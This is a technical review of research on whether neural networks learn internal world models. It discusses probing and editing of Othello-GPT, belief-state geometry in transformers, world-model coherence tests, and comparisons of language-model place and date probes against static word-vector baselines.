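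In the proof, the agent's choices between bets reveal a transition probability. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 30% of the time. The agent must press it 100 times, and its first action commits it to a goal of seeing the door open either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. A competent agent chooses "more than $k$" when $k$ is small and "at most $k$" when $k$ is large. It switches near $k=30$, and dividing that number by the 100 presses gives approximately the door's probability of opening. For a transition probability of 0.3 and $\delta=0.1$, the error bound is 0.22 for 11-step goals and 0.07 for 101-step goals.

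Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for every one-step goal but whose choices carry no information about the environment's transition probabilities. Their method for recovering these probabilities from an agent's choices therefore doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, it did work for agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

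*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, if $\delta$ is below one half, and to partially observed environments. The second extension holds even if all states look identical to the agent, because the goals refer to the hidden states and an agent with unlimited time can reach those states by moving at random. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the result false.

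The theorem gives some reason to expect world models in capable agents, but it does not predict what a linear probe will find. It shows how to recover the model from the agent's choices and places no condition on the agent's activations. The agent need not use the model to plan, and the model could be spread through the network in a form that no linear probe can read, so a failed probe doesn't contradict the theorem. Probing may also find knowledge in an agent that plans too badly to meet the theorem's conditions, as Richens and colleagues point out.

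The theorem does not settle the case of OpenVLA either. No one has shown that OpenVLA meets the required bound on failure across long sequences of goals. The extracted model also covers every action in every state, whereas Molinari and colleagues' probes predict only what follows from the robot's usual behavior. A probe could predict this perfectly without any information about what would happen if the arm did something else.

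## Games and synthetic worlds with a known state

In a board game or an artificial language, a short program can compute the exact state after any sequence of tokens, which gives a probe an exact target. No one can write such a program for video of a kitchen. A single token usually reveals very little about the state, so probes on later activations should be more accurate than probes on the token embeddings at layer 0, whether or not the network has learned the rules. Harder baselines to beat are probes on an untrained network and probes on a simple summary of the history, such as a list of the squares that players have taken.

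### Othello: from black and white to mine and yours

Li and colleagues credit earlier researchers who trained language models on chess transcripts and inferred from the predicted moves that the models tracked the board. Li and colleagues built Othello-GPT to look for the board inside the network, which the chess researchers hadn't done. The main version of Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. To rule out memorization, Li and colleagues trained another version without any game that opens with C5, which removed about a quarter of the game tree. That version's top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

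The probes classified each square as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. A probe that identified every occupied square but assigned colors at random would be wrong half as often, or about 23.5% of the time. This is a rough estimate of the error rate achievable from a simple summary of the history.

| Network | Linear probe, lowest error (%) | Two-layer probe, lowest error (%) |
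|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

By this measure, the linear probes recovered little or no information about color from any of the networks, while the two-layer probes recovered a great deal, but only from the trained ones. The extra layer cut the error by about one point on the untrained network and by almost 19 points on the network trained on random games, so the probe's own computation is unlikely to explain the larger gain. Probes of moderate size were most accurate on squares that had held their current state for a while, and less accurate on squares that had just changed or had stayed the same for a very long time.

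Li and colleagues then edited the activations. They picked one square, such as a white disc on E6, and used gradient descent to adjust the vector $x$ until the probe $p_\theta$ reported a board $B'$ with that disc turned black:

$$x' \leftarrow x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L\big(p_\theta(x),B'\big)}{\partial x}$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the probe's cross-entropy and $\alpha$ is the step size. After a single edit, later attention layers read the unedited vectors at earlier positions and partly restored the old board, so the researchers repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth onward. They then compared the $N$ legal moves on the altered board with the network's top $N$ predictions and counted both wrong and missing moves. Over 1,000 cases, the average fell from 2.68 errors to 0.12. It fell from 2.59 to 0.06 on another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach and that therefore can't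 have appeared in training.

Nanda and colleagues explain why the linear probes had failed. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, so its color is the exclusive or of ownership and turn, which a linear probe can't compute, as in the negation example. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probe accuracy rises from 90.9% at the earliest layer in their table to 99.6% near the last. Their control probe on an untrained network scores at most 37%, while always answering "empty" would score about 53%, so the control probe probably fitted badly. Li and colleagues' figures are a better measure of what a probe can read from a network with random weights.

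The edits also became simpler. Adding a multiple of the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream at each layer cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc cut them from 2.73 to 0.02.

Nanda and colleagues also trained a probe to predict which discs the latest move had flipped. It reached an F1 score of 97%, and subtracting its direction for one flipped disc cut the errors from 1.69 to 0.49. The network therefore represents the latest update as well as the resulting board. With only eight layers, it can't apply sixty such updates one after another, so it must compute the current board more in parallel.

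### A board or many local rules

Othello-GPT might work out the whole board and then apply one general test of legality, or it might rely on many local rules that each cover a pattern of a few squares and are right often enough. To find out, Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probe got all 64 squares right with the earliest layer at which the network's own output got all the legal moves right. In the first half of the game, the board was right at an earlier layer. From about the thirtieth move, the legal moves were sometimes right first, and this happened more often toward the end. Late in the game, most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be legal, so a shortcut may be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still worked in endgames, with 0.11 errors on average, which suggests that the network uses both the board and shortcuts.

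Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, tried a more drastic edit on a retrained copy. He inverted the linear probe to get a 512-number vector for any desired board, then replaced the entire residual stream at the current position with that vector. The output still largely separated legal from illegal moves on the new board. In about 28,000 tests, the replacement worked best after layers 4 and 5, although the probe was most accurate at layer 6. So the layer where a probe reads a state best may not be the layer where the network relies on it most.

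Smaller edits had side effects. Flipping the disc on A1 also flipped B2, and Baldwin could not tell whether the network or the probe had mixed the two squares. Baldwin also trained a model on games between players who favored one corner of the board. A probe identified the favored corner with 99% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 93% on a model trained on unbiased games, which would not be expected to represent the preference. Discs pile up in the favored corner, so the preference can be inferred from the board. Editing the preference could change the model's top-ranked move but never reversed its ranking of moves.

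The edits are strong evidence that Othello-GPT represents a board and uses it, but much weaker evidence about how it computes that board. A model that used hundreds of local rules to fill in the board square by square could pass all of these tests.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

An Othello transcript fully determines the board. In many other worlds the tokens only give hints about the state, and the best any predictor can do is to keep a probability for each possibility, called a belief state. A hidden Markov model is the standard example. It moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. If $\eta$ is the row of current probabilities and $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the chance of emitting token $x$ while moving from state $i$ to state $j$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

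$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

The denominator, in which $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the update with a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. The process emits 0 in state $S_0$, 1 in state $S_1$ and 0 or 1 at random in state $S_R$, then moves to the next state in the cycle. An observer who joins midway gives each state a probability of one third.

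Suppose the first token is 1. $S_0$ never emits a 1, $S_1$ always does, and $S_R$ does half the time, so $S_1$ is twice as likely as $S_R$ to have produced it. The process has since moved to the next state, so it is now in $S_R$ with probability 2/3 and $S_0$ with probability 1/3. If the next token is 0, these two states are equally likely to have produced it, and after the next move the process is in $S_0$ or $S_1$ with probability 1/2 each.

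| Tokens so far | $S_0$ | $S_1$ | $S_R$ | Chance that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

After both "1, 0" and "0, 1", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the beliefs differ. The token after that is 1 with probability 3/4 in the first case and certainly 0 in the second. A probe that recovers the belief therefore recovers more than the network's next-token prediction.

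The team trained small transformers on sequences from such models and fitted a linear map $b\approx Wa+c$ from the activation $a$ to the correct belief $b$. For a process called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. The linear map reproduced that fractal from 64-dimensional activations. The fit improved during training, and a map fitted on 20% of the inputs worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs and refitted the map, it sent every activation to the middle of the triangle.

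These comparisons don't include a simple summary of the history. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, show what a good one would look like. An attention head adds up contributions from earlier tokens, so it can correct the starting belief $\pi$ for each token separately:

$$\bar r=\pi+\sum_{s=1}^{d}\Big[\Pr(S_d\mid z_s)-\pi\Big]$$

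Here $z_s$ is the token at position $s$ and $S_d$ is the state after $d$ tokens. In the example above, this sum gives 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 after "1, 0". Each token on its own rules out $S_R$, so the sum subtracts the probability of $S_R$ twice. A linear probe on the concatenated token embeddings could compute the same sum, so such a probe is the natural baseline for a belief probe.

In one-layer transformers trained on Mess3, the activations after attention form a fractal close to the one these separate corrections would produce when added together. Older tokens count for less, by a factor of 0.55 per step in one of the processes. The activations match the true beliefs only after the feed-forward layer. This change between attention and the feed-forward layer is better evidence of Bayesian updating than the improvement over layer 0, because no sum of separate corrections can produce it.

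Shai and colleagues also tested whether the activations hold more than the next-token forecast. They used a process that emits two random bits and then their exclusive or, for which many different beliefs give the same forecast. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs with an R squared of 0.95, but matched distances between next-token forecasts with an R squared of only 0.31. The map worked only on the joined activations of all layers, a much longer vector that leaves more room for overfitting. Shai and colleagues also mention a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts this process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so a failed linear probe wouldn't have shown that the network lacked them.

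Beliefs about a large world can need more dimensions than the residual stream has. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained networks on five independent processes at once, with one token for each combination of outputs. A joint belief about all five processes varies in 242 dimensions, whereas five separate beliefs need only 10. The trained networks used about 10, and linear regression recovered each belief separately. When the processes depended on each other in ways that separate beliefs can't capture, the networks still learned separate beliefs first. For independent processes, the chance that one is in state A while another is in state B is the product of two chances, which no linear probe can compute from the separate beliefs. A linear probe for the joint state could therefore fail even though the network tracks every process.

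### A hidden variable in ordinary text

All of these processes are toy languages, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, ran the test on text closer to English. The language model Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea nudged its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and at each token the active one stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbors. Jerpelea trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the text alone, then compared its activations with the beliefs of an ideal observer who knows the ring and Gemma's probabilities.

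A linear probe on the best layer reached an R squared of 0.49 and identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer. Probing a transformer trained on unsteered text gave much worse results. The most informative control was a transformer trained on text with the same eight directions, where each direction lasted as long as in the ring documents but could be followed by any of the other seven. Probing this control on the ring documents gave an R squared of 0.41.

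Most of the 0.49 therefore comes from recognizing the traces that each direction leaves in the words, and only about 0.08 depends on having trained with the right transition rule. Before the first switch in each document, where the rule doesn't help, the two models scored the same. Comparisons with token embeddings or random weights could not have separated these two contributions, because that requires a second network that learned the same states with different dynamics.

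Jerpelea also averaged the activations for each direction over those opening stretches, so that no earlier state could affect the averages. The eight averages partly formed a circle, and the true order of the ring fitted them better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In both control models, the true order did not fit unusually well.

A network could also predict such data without tracking beliefs, by counting which token tends to follow the last one or two. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) tests for this in the pretrained model Qwen3-1.7B. It trains probes to recover the predictions of such counting methods on hidden Markov data, then swaps the corresponding part of the activations between inputs to see whether the model's output changes to match.

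### Grammar across layers and training

The hidden state of a sentence includes its grammatical structure. In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) built an artificial grammar with three levels of rules that expand each symbol into two or three others until only words remain. The transformer was given all but the last word of a sentence and had to predict the missing word. Three neighboring words may belong to one phrase or span two, so short-range patterns are ambiguous and the model has to infer the larger structure.

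Parley trained linear probes for three hidden symbols at every layer from 0 up, at four points in the model's training between about 1,000 and 2 million steps. Each probe's input was the vector at the last word of the phrase that its symbol generates. In the test sentences, the highest symbol generates a nine-word phrase, and the layer 0 vector at the last word encodes only that word.

When the hidden symbols became readable during training is more informative than the gap over layer 0. The loss fell in steps, and Parley had calculated in advance what the loss should be if the model used three-word patterns, then the lower rules, then all the rules. Each hidden symbol became readable at the stage that requires it, with the highest appearing last and only from the middle layer onward. The earliest checkpoint, taken when the model had learned only local patterns, works much like an untrained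 control. Probes for the missing word showed that the second half of the network used the information about hidden symbols to predict that word.

When every rule in the training data had three parts, so the structure was unambiguous, a three-layer network did not need that division. Its first layer supported the best possible prediction from the lowest level of rules, its second from the lowest two levels, and its third from all levels.

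### Atari screens that already show the state

IRIS is a learned simulator that predicts the next frames of an Atari game so that an agent can practice inside it. One network turns each frame into 16 tokens, and a transformer predicts the tokens that follow. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) trained linear probes to predict object positions in Breakout and Pong. For the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, the R squared was 0.83 before the transformer and 0.85 at its best layer.

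IRIS is built to predict dynamics, so the lack of a gap between probes on its transformer activations and probes on its token embeddings can't mean that it learned none. The gap is missing because the label is the ball's position, which a single frame shows and the tokens already contain. Zhang acknowledges that single-frame probes may miss what the transformer adds over time. The ball's velocity would be a better target, because one frame doesn't reveal it.

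The study's other baselines are hard to interpret. A probe on raw pixels scored −1.31 for the ball and one on a randomly initialized model scored −1.21, both far worse than always guessing the average position. The pixels contain the ball, and all the linear probes used the same penalty on large weights, so these scores probably reflect overfitting. Zhang also pushed activations along the probes' directions and found that larger pushes changed the predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. Almost any direction would show this pattern, so the more important test is whether the predicted ball moves as the push was meant to move it.

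### Reading a state and knowing how it changes

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as a mapping of a world, "ideally a homomorphism". Write $\delta(q,a)$ for the state that follows state $q$ after token $a$, and $\phi(q)$ for the model's representation of $q$. The mapping is a homomorphism if the model has an update $g$ of its own that keeps in step:

$$\phi\big(\delta(q,a)\big)=g\big(\phi(q),a\big)$$

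A probe for the current state tests only $\phi$. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces tests of the whole relation that use only the model's outputs. The compression test checks that the model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and looks for the shortest continuations that are legal after only one of them. The model passes if it accepts those continuations after that sequence and rejects them after the other.

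A test that checks single predictions is much easier to pass. In the team's example, a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, players drop discs until the grid is full. A program that names columns at random, storing nothing about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions but fails the distinction test completely.

The main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan, written as sequences of turns on a map of 4,580 intersections. Transformers trained on these rides predicted a legal turn nearly 100% of the time, and their activations appeared to encode the taxi's current location. But the models did badly on the new tests. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' outputs, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. Route planning broke down once the researchers added detours. A probe can recover the location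 even when the implied map is incoherent, because it needs the location only on typical routes and ignores everything else in the vector. A model fails the compression test, however, if any trace of the route affects which turns it allows. In Othello, the model trained on random games passed, but the one trained on championship games did not.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked what a model assumes when it learns something new. They gave every state a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the model on a few labeled sequences from this dataset $D$, and looked at its predictions $\hat m_D$ for other sequences. If the model organizes sequences by state, two sequences that reach the same state should get the same prediction. Averaged over many datasets, this agreement is

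$$\mathrm{R\text{-}IB}=\mathbb E\big[\mathbf 1\{\hat m_D(X_i)=\hat m_D(X_j)\}\ \big|\ \phi(X_i)=\phi(X_j)\big]$$

where $\phi(X)$ now stands for the true state that sequence $X$ reaches. A second score measures how often sequences that reach different states get different predictions. Without it, a model that always gave the same answer would look perfect.

Othello models did poorly, and tended to treat boards with the same legal next moves alike. In another experiment, a transformer that predicted planetary orbits accurately was fine-tuned to predict the force on each planet. The law of gravity implied by its answers was nonsense and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

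Vafa and colleagues argue that many descriptions of a state may be readable from the same activations, and that probing can't show which of them the model uses. That is a fair criticism of probing alone. But fine-tuning is also biased, toward whatever information the network can most easily turn into an answer, and legal moves are readily available in a network trained to produce them. The Othello edits show that the board representation also affects the output, even where fine-tuning uses other information first.

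### Features the next token does not need

Othello-GPT is trained only to predict the next legal move, so it's unclear why it would represent discs that have no bearing on that move. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trace such features to the training signal. A feature at one position can help predict the next token (direct learning). It can also help predict later tokens, because later positions attend to this one (pre-caching). Or it can be a by-product of a computation that is useful at other positions, because the network uses the same weights at every position (circuit sharing).

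When the researchers blocked the training signals for both pre-caching and circuit sharing in two toy tasks, probes recovered the unneeded feature much less well. For Othello, they split every training step into its three sources and added up how much each source had pushed the network toward its final representation of a square. The table gives 95% confidence intervals.

| Source of the signal | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that don't |
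|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The network gets no clear direct signal about squares that don't affect the next move, but the other two sources still train it to represent them. Probes read these squares better than chance but less accurately than the rest at every layer, and the gap grows with depth. This explains much of the disagreement with Vafa and colleagues. Two boards with the same legal moves differ only in ways that don't affect the direct signal, so the network represents the difference more weakly, and fine-tuning may not use it. Rofin and colleagues also mention a 2024 study that decoded future moves from a chess-playing network, which is also information beyond the immediate output.

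A stricter hypothesis is that a network encodes a feature if and only if predicting the next token requires it. In May 2026, a researcher working with small transformers published two predictions based on this hypothesis before training the models. Each was that a particular feature would be absent, meaning that a probe on the trained network would beat one on an untrained network by no more than 0.10.

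The first case used paths through a maze. The next step depends only on the current cell and the goal, so activations late in the path should no longer encode the starting cell. The probe still identified it with an accuracy of 0.20, compared with 0.05 on the untrained network. The second case used logs of requests to a web server, and the probe was used to recover a running count of large responses. The gap between the trained and untrained networks was 0.29, and 0.22 after correcting for position in the session.

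Both predictions failed. Attention may copy the starting cell forward from the beginning of the sequence, but the count appears nowhere in the input, so the network has to add it up. The models are small and the result may not generalize, but it shows that a probe can beat an untrained control on a feature that isn't needed for the next prediction.

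## Static word vectors in place of activations

A researcher can calculate exactly what the tokens reveal about the state in an Othello game or a hidden Markov model, but not in ordinary text. The words in a place name, for example, may already reveal much about where the place is, because of the other words that appear near them across a corpus. A probe on a language model's activations can use these associations regardless of what else the model has computed. To measure how well a probe can do with these associations alone, a researcher can rerun a published probing study with static word vectors in place of the activations, keeping the same items, training-test split, probe type and metric.

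The studies that researchers have rerun with static word vectors concern places, dates, pain and emotion. These targets are mostly fixed attributes, such as the location of Los Angeles or the year of Cleopatra's death, so the results can't show directly whether a transformer represents change. They do help in interpreting any accuracy gap between activations and token embeddings, because they show how much of a probe's score can come from word associations alone and offer ways to find out what accounts for the rest.

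### A map and a timeline in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a literal map of the world from a language model. They ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, along with other datasets, through Llama-2 and Pythia models and saved the activation at each name's last token. They used ridge regression on these activations to predict each place's latitude and longitude or each figure's year of death. In Llama-2-70B, R squared was 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for historical figures, but only 0.36 for locations within New York City. Scores rose steadily through the first half of the layers and were higher in larger models. Probes with a hidden layer did little better than linear ones, and sometimes did worse.

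They also raised an objection to their own result. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country, active whenever a name refers to a place there. A linear probe could weight each direction by that country's latitude and so put every place at the center of its country. The model would represent only which country a place is in, and the probe would have learned where the countries are from its labels.

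To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place, they measured the proximity error, which is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the place's country was left out. The probes tended to put an unseen country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. For historical figures, leaving out a century barely changed the error (0.115 against 0.119). They called this weak evidence that the model itself represents space, and acknowledged that a hierarchy of features for membership in groupings other than countries could produce the same pattern.

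After jacob_drori (2024) posted a similar map on LessWrong in *There is a globe in your LLM*, one commenter expected that simple statistical associations between nearby place names would produce much the same result. Another replied that people had been extracting such knowledge from word embeddings from the start. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that this earlier work on word embeddings covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations.

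### The same probes on word vectors

Barenholtz ran the comparison on Gurnee and Tegmark's released datasets. He represented each name as the average of its words' static vectors. He also extracted new activations from Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B, using validation data to choose the layer, and scored the static vectors and the activations on the same 6,690 places and 7,316 historical figures. The table gives R squared on those held-out items.

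| Representation | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 0, last token | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 0, last token | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Llama-2-7B, average of all input embeddings | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-2.8B, average of all input embeddings | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-2.8B, selected layer | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
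| Llama-2-7B, selected layer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Static vectors explain about half the variance, and activations from both transformers explain clearly more. Llama-2 still reaches 0.86 on latitude when its activations are cut to 300 principal components, the length of a GloVe vector, so the difference is not due to the activation vectors being longer.

The layer 0 scores are surprisingly high for vectors that usually encode only the last fragment of a name, possibly because name endings are informative. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the United Kingdom has many more railway stations in their data than any other country, so even "Station" gives some information about location. Averaging the embeddings of all the tokens in a name raises the latitude score by only 0.02 to 0.04, so the missing fragments account for little of the gap on places, though they account for nearly half of the gap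 on year of death.

An average of word vectors also can't distinguish places that share a name, such as the 31 US counties called Washington. Barenholtz therefore tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each entity as well as for each word. For places with an entity vector, those vectors score 0.79 on both coordinates, compared with 0.61 and 0.66 for averaged Wikipedia2Vec word vectors. On the same places, Llama-2-7B scores 0.89 and 0.90, and Pythia 0.77 and 0.81. For year of death, the entity vectors score 0.80, almost as high as Llama-2's 0.82.

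The entity vectors and Pythia have about the same R squared, but their median errors are 2,448 km and 1,192 km. R squared depends on squared errors, so Pythia's errors must be much smaller for the typical item and larger for a minority. Llama-2's median error is 758 km.

The entity vectors also have two advantages over a transformer. Each vector is already matched to the correct entity, whereas a transformer has to infer the entity from its name, and the vectors were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. Barenholtz presents them as proof that fixed associations can support such a probe once the entity is known, not as a fair competitor to a language model.

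### How word counts produce circles, lines and maps

The word counts behind static vectors contain no coordinates. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how a map can nevertheless emerge. Their starting point is that the frequency with which two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear in the same stretch of text, and $P_i$ the overall probability of word $i$. Methods such as Word2Vec approximately learn vectors whose dot products reproduce this table of associations:

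$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}\approx\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

An entry is positive if the two words appear together more often than chance would predict, and negative if they do so less often. Suppose the table for the four seasons looks like this:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Spring | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Summer | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
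| Autumn | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Two numbers per word are enough to reproduce the table exactly. Let winter be (1, 0), spring (0, 1), summer (−1, 0) and autumn (0, −1). The dot products of these vectors match every entry in the table, such as −1 for winter and summer and 0 for winter and spring. The four points lie on a circle in calendar order, even though the table records only how strongly pairs of words are associated.

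Without autumn, the other three seasons have a beginning, a middle and an end. Their points form an open arc with first coordinates 1, 0 and −1, so a linear probe can read the order from that coordinate alone.

Karkada and colleagues derive the general case, in which the association between two words depends only on their distance along a continuum. Each principal component of the word vectors is then a wave along the continuum, and the slowest waves have the largest amplitudes. Months therefore form a circle, and years form an open curve with ripples from the faster waves. For places, the largest components vary slowly across the map in different directions, and a linear probe can combine them into latitude and longitude. For evenly spaced words on a continuum that wraps around, the probe's squared error falls at least as fast as $r^{-1/D}$, where $r$ is the number of components it uses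 and $D$ is 1 for time and 2 for a map.

Word vectors trained on Wikipedia show the predicted shapes for months, years and the 48 contiguous US states, and so do activations of the language model Gemma 2 2B. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because many articles discuss the wars. The months still form a circle after the researchers erase all information about which months appear together. "Ski" appears more often near "December" and "beach" near "August", and ten such seasonal words are enough to restore the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" don't restore it. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends this kind of explanation to categories and subcategories.

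Barenholtz found similar clues for places. GloVe vectors of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while those of western places are closer to the names of American universities. No small group of words accounts for the whole signal. When he removed the 20 dimensions that best capture country names, latitude R squared fell by 0.095 from 0.47, compared with 0.032 when he used matched random words instead.

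Ordinary word statistics would thus lead one to expect a circle or a map in a transformer's activations, so the shape alone is poor evidence of further computation. But the theory covers only word vectors, which have no context. In static vectors, "May" is out of place among the months because it is also a verb. In Gemma, when the prompt makes the meaning clear, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer. Karkada and colleagues do not explain this effect, which is the kind of contribution that the difference in probe performance between activations and static vectors should measure.

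### Countries, centuries and the order within them

R squared on these targets barely measures fine detail. A predictor that receives only a place's true country, and answers with the average position of that country's training places, reaches 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Barenholtz calls this an oracle because it uses the correct label. The corresponding oracle for year of death, which receives only the century, reaches 1.00 after rounding. Years spread evenly over a century have a variance of about 833, while the figures' years of death have a standard deviation of roughly 450 and so a variance of about 200,000, which means that variation within a century accounts for less than half a percent of the total.

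To measure fine detail separately, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true positions and correlated the remainders. Within countries, the correlation for latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2, 0.20 for Pythia and 0.06 for GloVe. Within centuries, the correlation never exceeded 0.12. Replacing each Llama-2 prediction with the average prediction for that place's country raised the latitude score from 0.88 to 0.93. Most of the transformers' lead over GloVe therefore comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century.

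These correlations understate what the activations contain, because a probe trained to minimize error over the whole world mostly fits differences between countries. Barenholtz also subtracted from the activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country label, then trained a new probe on the remainder. R squared dropped to 0.01, which was almost inevitable because only 4% of the variance in latitude lies within countries. But the correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude in Llama-2, and to 0.47 and 0.49 in Pythia.

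Subtracting the part of Llama-2's activations that static vectors predict lowers R squared on the coordinates from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, while removing random directions with the same variance changes almost nothing. Both kinds of vector identify the country, so we can't tell from that drop alone what they have in common. Once country labels are removed, subtracting the static part lowers the correlations within countries from 0.55 and 0.53 to 0.46 and 0.39. So the transformer and the static vectors share mainly country membership, and most of Llama-2's ordering within countries is not linearly predictable from averaged word vectors. Adding the static vectors to the probe's input, as in conditional probing, raises R squared by at most 0.01, so they offer almost nothing that the activations lack.

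This remaining order is the best evidence in the study for a representation finer than a list of countries, though it might still come from smaller groups, such as states or provinces. The evidence is weak at the scale of a city. When Gurnee and Tegmark held out a whole borough of New York City, the proximity error in Llama-2-70B rose from 0.262 to 0.433, not far from the 0.5 of random guessing. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) took models without task-specific training, grouped their hidden states for locations in Los Angeles, and found the groups scattered almost at random across the map.

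Holding out whole continents is a harder test than holding out countries, because a held-out country's neighbors remain in the training data. Every representation Barenholtz tested did worse than always guessing the average position. R squared for latitude and longitude, respectively, was −0.22 and −0.64 for Llama-2, −0.52 and −0.89 for GloVe, and −0.03 and −0.68 for the entity vectors. With the Americas held out, Llama-2's median error in longitude was about 152 degrees.

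This failure is weaker evidence against an internal map than it seems. If the model stores positions along a curve, as the co-occurrence theory predicts, a linear probe fitted to one part of the curve will mispredict positions on the rest. In the seasons example, a probe trained on winter, spring and summer uses only the first coordinate, so it gives autumn the same date as spring, even though all four points are in the right order on the circle.

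For time, only the language models generalized to held-out data. When Barenholtz held out blocks of death years, R squared was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but negative for all the static vectors, including the entity vectors at −0.27. Three of the five blocks had training data on both sides, so the test was partly one of interpolation rather than extrapolation.

### Pain and emotion

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a direction in the activations of 25 language models that separates sentences about painful situations from matched sentences about fear, anger or harmless bodily sensations. To find it, they subtracted the average activation of the control sentences from that of the pain sentences. The direction reached an AUC between 0.91 and 1.00 on held-out natural-language sentences. Barenholtz got 0.85 to 0.88 with averaged word vectors, and the best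 baseline using surface features such as keywords reached 0.73.

Word vectors also reproduced a result that had seemed to show the direction was specific to pain. In the language models, the pain direction's cosine similarity with the fear direction averaged only 0.12, but it rose to 0.58 when neutral sentences served as the controls for both. The original controls included fear, so subtracting them had removed most of the overlap. Static vectors gave similarities near 0 with the original controls and between 0.54 and 0.61 with neutral ones. They were much worse than the language models at separating pain from intense positive experiences, with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.71. Tagliabue and colleagues also found that adding the direction to a model's activations changes which actions the model selects. Static vectors can't reproduce or refute this kind of evidence.

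When studying emotions, researchers often try to rule out word associations by banning emotion words from the text, but a ban on "desperate" leaves in the words that tend to appear near it. Barenholtz used stories written under such a ban. Averaged word vectors identified which of twelve emotions a story expressed in 41% to 51% of stories on new topics, compared with 8% for random guessing. Directions taken from the static vectors of the twelve emotion names, without any training stories, got 28% to 33%. In a large set of Reddit comments, removing every comment with an emotion word or a synonym lowered the AUC by only about 0.01.

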